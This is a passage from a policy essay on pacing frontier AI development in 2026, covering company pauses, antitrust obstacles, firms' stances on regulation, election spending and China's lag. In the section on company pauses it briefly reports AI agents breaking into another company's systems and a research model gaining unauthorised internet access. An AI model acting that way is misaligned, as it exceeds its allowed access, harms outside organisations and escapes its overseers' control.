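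### What the companies have done so far

Amodei's September essay set out three steps, of which Anthropic could take only the first alone. For the first step, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who had begun work by the end of November. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei expected this to need government support, partly for legal reasons. The third step would bring in authoritarian governments.

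The November essay by Anthropic's CEO proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing. He also described several voluntary actions as first steps towards following it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he had disclosed a training delay. A delay by the leading company is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because the company gives something up by delaying. Still, Anthropic ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index that month, so the delay had not made it lose the lead.

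Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for voluntary pacing because a firm that slows down alone also decides for itself how much slower is safe. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot enforce this.

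OpenAI has stopped some of its work at least three times in 2026. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and that the company might have to pace development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

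These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without a law. But they were short, and at least the first and last were responses to failures of the company's own systems. A company has good reason to stop and repair a system it cannot contain, whatever its rivals do. Pacing requires a company to hold back even when its own training is going well.

Short pauses also do little to reduce a firm's chance of winning. In Gan's contest formula, a firm that is level with two rivals has a 33.3% chance of winning the main prize. If it alone stops for 12 days, its chance falls to 32.7%, and if it stops for a year, to 17%. OpenAI's pauses are therefore little evidence of whether it could take the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research and stay competitive.

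There is also little sign that OpenAI's rivals slowed down in response. Google matched OpenAI's best model around the time of the September pause, though it had presumably trained its own model well before then. It released several more models in October and November.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page document shows what the companies would accept together: four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Basu read it as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

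Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Both descriptions are fair, because the accord provides for better precautions but sets no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, safety requirements of this kind leave the race about as fast as before. That may be why even Meta signed, though its chief executive had refused to join the calls for pacing.

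However, the accord might help firms slow down if its evaluators also reported how capable each company's unreleased models were. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that information can be enough to sustain pacing without a limit on speed. An audit of safety procedures alone would not provide it.

As Basu noted, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If the report is right, the company had the information it needed and did not act on it, which is a reason to have evaluators report to somebody outside the company.

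### Agreeing on what to limit

Fudenberg and Koh treat capability as a single number that both firms can observe. Real companies would first have to agree on how to measure it. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune reported. Companies that want to slow down might therefore disagree about whether they are doing so.

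On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on capability that would rise over time, to try to solve this. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is attractive because inspectors could give every company's model the same hidden text and measure how well it predicts each word.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Suppose two models predict text equally well, and one company then spends months rewarding its model for writing working software. That model could become far more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, without getting better at predicting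 text. It would stay under the limit, while a rival that had improved its model by making it better at predicting text would have to stop.

A poor measure can cause an agreement to fail even among sincere companies. Each might keep to the limit, see its rivals still becoming more capable, and conclude that they were cheating. Several measures together would be harder to game, but the companies would have to agree on how to weight them. Each would prefer the tests on which its rivals do best, since the rivals would then reach the limit first.

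The exchange is still modest evidence that companies can make progress without a law. One competitor proposed a common measure and another published its own results within a week, though neither promised to slow down if the other refused.

### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Sacks told the companies to stop asking for an antitrust waiver and to agree not to build superintelligence. These demands conflict if that agreement would be illegal. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Some legal experts think an industry-wide pause could count as an "output restriction" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

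On 18 September subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had already refused to join the push for a slowdown, citing liability and competition. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, points out that the plaintiffs now make the same argument against his four rivals. Meta could still slow down on its own, but the other companies can hardly count on it to do so.

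If a court accepted the plaintiffs' argument in the lawsuit, companies would also have reason to avoid the public statements that voluntary pacing relies on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms need no agreement, because each one watches its rival and reacts. But when racing and pacing are both equilibria, the firms need some reason to expect pacing, the better one, and a public statement is the simplest way to create that expectation.

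The companies disagree about how serious the obstacle is. Amodei asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, through a standards body or through waivers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said he did not expect to need a waiver and OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He pointed to airlines, which may share sensitive information to prevent accidents. The Obama administration also made clear that companies could share information about cyberattacks.

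Lehane's examples support cooperation on safety more than they support a slowdown. Airlines, for instance, exchange reports of engine faults without agreeing to fly less. The same distinction appears in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), which concentrates on joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, and argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the case where the legal problem is most acute.

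Measures narrower than a general exemption could reduce the uncertainty. In March, Lawfare published proposals for legal safe harbours, which would protect specified kinds of cooperation, and for new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under this guidance, the agencies would judge safety research by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law.

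Critics doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to organise safety talks without an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because the regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name".

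Their suspicion of a waiver is reasonable, because companies that may legally agree to develop more slowly could also use their meetings to agree on prices or write standards that suit themselves. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that technology executives could sustain an arrangement like OPEC, whose members jointly limit oil production, because the executives are too used to cutthroat competition. But if she is right, they would also struggle to sustain a voluntary slowdown.

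Concern about cartels is a better argument against an antitrust waiver than against a law. If Congress set the limit and a public agency enforced it, the companies would not have to negotiate it among themselves. Rejecting both a law and a waiver would leave each company to slow down alone, or to hope that its rivals respond to its example.

Companies can do more under present law than most have done. Lawfare quotes one market leader that expects to slow down or pause if others "at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner". This promise requires nothing of the company until rivals slow down, so alone it is weak evidence of sincerity. It is much stronger evidence if the company also lets evaluators report on its unreleased models, because rivals can then check that it is keeping the promise. A firm that asks for a law but refuses such inspection is harder to defend against Sacks's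 charge than one that merely keeps racing.

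## Which firms have backed which rules

If a firm's place in the race decided which rules it wanted, the record since 2023 would show leaders accepting delays that applied equally to all firms but resisting thresholds that bound them first. Close followers would welcome those thresholds. Distant followers would not mind a slower race, but would object to fixed costs unless the rules exempted them. Under the theory of regulatory capture, the largest firms would also seek rules with fixed costs that smaller rivals could not afford.

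Most rules that American states have adopted for frontier AI require only disclosure and exempt small developers. These rules delay nobody and cost each covered firm about the same, so whether a firm leads or trails should not affect its view of them. The large developers have still disagreed about them.

### Early positions

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month, and no other company had a public model as capable. This threshold rule would therefore mainly have stopped the leader. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he registered xAI, which did not yet have a model. A pause would have helped him catch up, but he had been calling AI a danger to humanity since 2014, before he had any AI company.

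In May 2023 Altman, whose company OpenAI led the field, asked the Senate for an agency that would license models above a set level of capability. He said the rules should not burden smaller companies or open-source projects. OpenAI had privately asked for less regulation in 2022, when it sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems like its own should not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI was at or near the front in both 2023 and 2025, so its rank cannot explain why he changed his position.

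Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Time noted that no Meta employees had signed, although many people regarded the company's AI division as close to the cutting edge. Meta's leaders have not endorsed such warnings since, regardless of how the company ranked among AI developers.

The firms first split over a specific bill in 2024, California's SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut a model down and a yearly outside audit. OpenAI, then the leader, opposed the bill and said such rules should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.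 Elon Musk supported the bill but called it a tough decision. Newsom vetoed it in September.

A rule that applies to the most expensive models affects the leading developer first, so the leader should be more likely to oppose it and trailing developers more likely to support it. That fits OpenAI's opposition to the bill and the support from Musk and Anthropic, who were both behind. But Google and Meta were also behind, and both opposed it.

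### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a much milder law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a firm at that threshold. The law is a fixed-cost rule with an exemption for small firms.

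Anthropic, then a close follower, endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI, which had just released GPT-5 and was again at or near the front, asked the governor to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a testing agreement with a federal agency. Meta put $20 million into a political group focused on California that year (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*).

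New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Leading developers criticised the version that the legislature passed in June 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said it was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, then signed it in December. By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke well of it.

Anthropic now lists SB 53, RAISE and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, among the bills it helped to pass. The list does not mention Clark's earlier objections to RAISE. Amodei says the company preferred disclosure rules because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so stricter laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. He says the evidence has since changed, and he now wants binding tests.

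Anthropic backed these bills when they were close to passing, but the laws mostly require what it was already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023. A company that cared only about its reputation could have supported SB 53 while giving up almost nothing, so the endorsement is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's more hesitant support for SB 1047 is stronger evidence, since that bill would have exposed it to audits and lawsuits.

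### The European code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The code therefore combines a fixed-cost rule for everyone with a threshold rule for the developers near the frontier.

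OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

A company's rank in the AI race explains little of this. The full signatories included both leading companies and ones far behind. xAI had just released Grok 4, which briefly gave it a claim to the lead, yet it accepted only the chapter aimed at leaders. Meta had fallen back after a disappointing release that spring, and a firm in its position had little reason to oppose a threshold rule that would bind its rivals first.

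Signing also added little to companies' obligations, because the Act binds them whether they sign or not. A signature can therefore be weak evidence that a company supports the Act. Mistral signed the code even though it had lobbied in late 2023 against putting duties on developers of general-purpose models. A week before the code came out, its chief executive also joined other European business leaders in asking Brussels to postpone the Act's main rules for two years. Both requests make sense for a distant follower worried about fixed costs.

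### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban, the Financial Times reported. OpenAI had already asked the White House for pre-emption in March. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, calling it too blunt. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

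The alliance behind the ban fits poorly with the simplest version of the capture theory. Complying with many different state laws is a fixed cost, so a large firm that wanted to keep startups out would defend those laws. Several of the largest firms instead spent money to abolish them. They may have expected pre-emption to leave them with no rules, since the ban did not replace the state laws with a national standard. This would be a different kind of capture, in which an industry uses its influence to avoid regulation.

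By late 2026 the companies' positions had moved. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers. Anthropic would accept federal pre-emption of state laws only if the federal law were at least as strict as its own proposal. OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which state laws serve as a bridge to a national standard. States would keep the lead on matters such as child safety and energy, while the federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews. Google seems to defer to the federal government on national security but has taken no explicit position on pre-emption. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticised the patchwork of rules.

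### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their leaders put far more money into the 2026 elections than they had spent on any single bill. Much of it went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

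Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future announced that it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Fortune (2025). The first three have since passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) writes that the industry's super PACs aimed to block state rules and punish the legislators who promoted them.

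| Donor | Amount | Recipient and aim |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million each | Leading the Future: light national rules |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | $50 million promised, $25 million reportedly cancelled | Leading the Future |
| Meta | $65 million, of which it got $25 million back | Four super PACs: candidates friendly to AI |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action: stronger safeguards, but no election spending |
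| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First's super PAC |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Over $215,000 | Guardrails Alliance: stricter safety rules |

After its refunds, Meta had spent $40 million, the same as Anthropic. Meta's money could pay for campaigning, but Anthropic (2026) says that both its donations were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) had described the first donation as money to back candidates. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a group that receives $20 million for education can spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's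 first donation was at most a quarter of its total. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei's own donation did not carry the restriction.

The two networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, which wanted more regulation, spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyses campaign records and gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the networks spent on all the primaries. Despite the higher spending on his side, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

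The industry then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In the largest of these races, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

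Spending on state elections was less visible but may have achieved more. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that technology interests provided at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups active in California's legislative races. Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*, reported that at least nine Democrats with the industry's backing won seats. Some of this money was about issues other than AI safety. The donors included Uber and a cryptocurrency billionaire, and the new legislature will also decide where companies may build data centres. Still, Google was helping to fund opposition to state regulation in the same year that Hassabis called for a national regulator. A company that wants a single set of rules could hold both positions, provided that the national regulator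 is eventually created.

### OpenAI on both sides

OpenAI's conduct is the hardest to sum up, because people inside the company funded opposing causes. In June 2026 the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* to explain its positions and the growing role of outside political groups. The company told congressional staff that no such group spoke for it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputed the impression this gave, reporting that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, was among those who advised on setting up the Leading the Future network.

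In July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees had donated to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter the network their president, Brockman, was funding. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that Brockman later withdrew his support for Leading the Future after intense criticism. According to internal messages obtained by Lovely (2026) for *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, he did so because of pressure from staff. Two months later, Brockman and Altman proposed limits on how capable AI may become.

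The models of racing firms treat each company as a single player with one set of payoffs. That works poorly for OpenAI, whose president was funding opponents of regulation while its chief executive was discussing the need for a slowdown with the White House. OpenAI's rank in the race alone can't explain this difference, since both men worked for the same company.

### The summer of 2026

Within five weeks in the middle of the year, the heads of three leading developers, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, each published a plan for regulating frontier models. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, all three wanted outsiders to examine the most powerful models before release and an American-led body to set the standards. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan. Jack Clark, whose firm competes with Hassabis's, called it "excellent".

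Anthropic's plan was the strictest of the three, with an agency that could block a release. Under Google's plan, as Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, developers would certify their own compliance before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, and established audit firms would check each year whether they had followed their own procedures. OpenAI's policy agenda would strengthen an existing federal testing centre, but did not say whether the centre could stop a release. Anthropic was also the leader by September. The capture theory predicts that the leader would back the strictest plan if approval is a fixed cost, but one would also expect this of the company whose founders worry most.

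At the end of July, employees of AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the petition as companies. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

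A copy of the list published by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July shows where the first 1,134 signatories worked.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports that employees of xAI, Mistral, Amazon, Microsoft and Hugging Face also signed the petition. Together, these companies can have had only a few signatories on the first day. Support was therefore concentrated at the leading companies and weakest at those far behind, which have the least to lose from a delay.

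The signatures are a poor measure of what each company wants. People who worry about AI are more likely to join Anthropic, and people are more likely to sign a petition when their colleagues have. The signatures also required nothing of the companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the people behind the letter wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

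The petition appeared soon after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which alarmed people throughout the industry. The government had also just restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI with few published rules. A company that may have to withdraw a product at short notice has good reason to want written standards, whether it leads or trails. These two events explain better than rank why several firms acted at the same time, because no change in their ranks had given them all the same new interest.

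### The companies that stayed outside

Meta took the opposite position. According to Axios, Mark Zuckerberg argued in a memo published on the day of the petition that spreading powerful AI widely would protect people from a future in which a few companies and governments controlled it. Pielemeier and colleagues note that he rejects review before release and warns that America could lose its lead if it were delayed by even a month. He offers instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. He does not mention external audits in his statement.

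His offer could still be useful to a regulator, because officials who saw a model during training would learn about dangerous abilities earlier than officials who tested the finished product. The government would learn more than it does under an ordinary disclosure law, and Meta could still release whatever it liked. This seems a reasonable bargain for a company that considers the danger small and delay expensive.

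Musk has endorsed the calls for pacing, but his company is less welcoming towards actual rules. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so Musk can consistently oppose it and fear superintelligence, though endorsing pacing on social media demands less of him than complying with regulation would.

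Amazon signed the EU code and lobbied against state laws, which suits a large company that is far behind the leaders and wants one predictable set of duties. Microsoft's interests are less clear because its own models trail the leaders', but it owns a large stake in OpenAI and so could profit from rules that protect OpenAI's position. In 2023 it proposed licensing the most capable models and the data centres that train them. In late 2026 the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation", VandeHei and Allen reported.

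Developers and supporters of open-weight models mostly oppose strict rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised the July letter defending such models, which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed. Willison, a software developer, noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Cohere, whose chief executive called Amodei's plan a cartel, publishes the weights of some of its models. It is far behind the leading developers, and a company of its size would worry mainly about the fixed costs of such a plan.

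### How well rank predicts

The table sets out where seven developers stood at the end of 2026 and whether their conduct matches the prediction from their rank.

| Firm | Rank | Rule and its type | Stance | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leader | Waiting period before a model can help build the next (equal delay) | Proposed it | Yes |
| OpenAI | Close follower | Rising ceilings on capability (threshold) | Proposed them | Yes |
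| Google | Close follower | Certification of much more capable models (threshold and fixed cost) | Proposed it, voluntary at first | Yes |
| Meta | Close follower | Review before release (fixed cost) | Rejects it | No |
| SpaceXAI | Close follower | Pacing (equal delay); data disclosure (fixed cost) | Musk endorses pacing; xAI sued over disclosure | Mixed |
| Amazon | Distant follower | State laws and EU code (fixed cost) | Lobbied to block state laws; signed the code | Mixed |
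| Mistral | Distant follower | EU AI Act (fixed cost and threshold) | Tried to weaken and delay it; signed the code | Mixed |

The prediction is most accurate for the firms that want regulation. Anthropic was ahead and asked for a delay that would preserve its lead. OpenAI was just behind and asked for ceilings that Anthropic would probably reach first. Google proposed a check that applies only when a company releases something much more capable than before. Each firm chose a rule that suited its own position, as a selfish firm would, but a sincere firm might do the same if several rules would serve safety equally well.

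A firm's rank among AI developers is a poor predictor of whether it wants regulation. Meta has opposed strict rules both when it was far behind the leader and when it was close, although a limit on the leader would have helped it each time. Google opposed SB 1047 while it was behind OpenAI. In 2026, Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposite sides of the same election, although the two companies were almost level.

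The three clear successes are also weak statistical evidence. Leaving out the mixed cases, the prediction is right for three of four firms. If each firm had chosen its stance by tossing a coin, the prediction would do at least that well about 31% of the time.

### Other explanations

A company's business model also helps explain which rules it backs, beyond whether it leads or trails in AI. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and can profit from AI without selling access to its models, so it gains from cheap and widely available AI. It also had an open-weight strategy to protect, while Anthropic loses little from rules that make open release difficult. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in many small companies that would have to pay the fixed costs of complying with regulation. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies develop AI.

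OpenAI and Google signed the letter defending open-weight models and also proposed rules for frontier AI, so a company can support both. Mistral, which like Meta publishes model weights, signed the European safety chapter that Meta rejected.

The founders' beliefs explain their positions on regulation better than their companies' rank does. Musk supported the 2023 pause when he had no model, SB 1047 when he was catching up, and pacing in 2026 when he was a close follower. Amodei has wanted some form of regulation both as a follower and as the leader. Zuckerberg has resisted it throughout. If rank were the main cause, these positions should have changed as the companies rose or fell in rank, but they mostly did not.

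One weakness of this explanation is that the evidence for what the founders believe consists largely of their public statements, which are also part of the conduct that needs explaining. An executive who wanted a rule for commercial reasons would describe the danger in the same words as a sincere one. Beliefs formed before a company had anything to gain are more reliable evidence, as in Musk's case. So are actions against a company's commercial interests, such as Anthropic's decision, reported by VandeHei and Allen, to delay the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

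Altman fits the explanation least well. He asked for licensing in 2023, called mandatory approval disastrous in 2025, and proposed ceilings on capability in 2026. He may have changed his mind as the technology changed, or adapted to his audience, since the government he addressed in 2025 was hostile to regulation.

Public pressure explains when the companies acted better than it explains why they acted differently. Brockman cancelled his donation after a backlash, and Meta began to take back money in July. A Meta spokesperson told the New York Times only that the refunds were "adjustments". Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centre construction. But all the companies faced much the same public, and Meta still rejected the reviews that its rivals were requesting.

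Most plausibly, these causes act together. Beliefs and business models seem to determine whether a company wants binding rules at all, and its rank then influences which type it prefers. That would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both want limits but disagree about their form, and why Meta wants neither version.

Seven companies and about half a dozen episodes are too few to be confident of this, and the cases are not independent. Musk, Altman and Brockman founded OpenAI together, and Amodei worked there before he founded Anthropic, so the views of three companies partly come from one group of people. Executives also respond to each other's proposals within hours. Nearly every rule that has become law in America is too weak to cost a large developer much, and the strong proposals have not come close enough to passing for anyone to risk much by supporting them.

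The ranking changes too quickly to test clearly whether a firm's rank affects which rules it backs. Amodei's proposals in late November were at least as strict as those he made in September. Google briefly took the lead in between, but that would hardly have given him time to rewrite a policy. If Anthropic fell a year behind and still asked for equal delays, even though ceilings on the leader would serve it better, that would be much stronger evidence that its founders' beliefs matter more than its rank.

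## How far a US slowdown would also slow China

How much of its lead America would lose by slowing down depends on how long that lead is and on pass-through, the share of the delay that would also hold back Chinese developers. Several groups have measured the lead, but nobody has measured pass-through, so any estimate of it has to start from the routes by which American progress reaches China.

### How far behind Chinese models are

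The strongest Chinese open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. That model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the score 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind on 3 December.

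Part of that lag is the time since Moonshot's last release, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could already use it through Moonshot's own service. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it then scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.

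Most other estimates of the lag are longer, because they cover different abilities or older models. *Open-weight models* collects several estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

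| Source | What it compared with the best closed or American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months |
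| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI published its cybersecurity figure a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the figure may already be out of date. It is also unclear whether Chinese models are generally weaker at hacking than at other tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.2 level with an American model from December 2025 overall, but with a newer one, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some Chinese models look closer to American ones on public tests than they are.

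All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, so they may understate how far Chinese models are behind the ones American companies use internally. If an American company uses a model for three months before releasing it, a Chinese model three months behind the public frontier is six months behind the private one. Chinese companies may also hold models back, which would make the real gap smaller.

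The figures also measure a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap matters more for a slowdown, but it is harder to estimate. It could be longer, because Chinese companies have less computing power. But forecasts of a comfortable lead have also proved unreliable. In May Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

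### Learning from American models

The most disputed route is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how Chinese developers use American models to write training examples, supply step-by-step reasoning for a new model to imitate, remove errors from existing data, and grade a new model's answers while it learns.

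Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes nearly two thirds of these, made in just over six weeks, to operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), which compiles the figures, cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's allegations.

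In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges of two of these companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. One stage of training for his institute's own model used 20 billion. He thought Moonshot's and MiniMax's data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

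American security agencies consider distillation essential to China's progress. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

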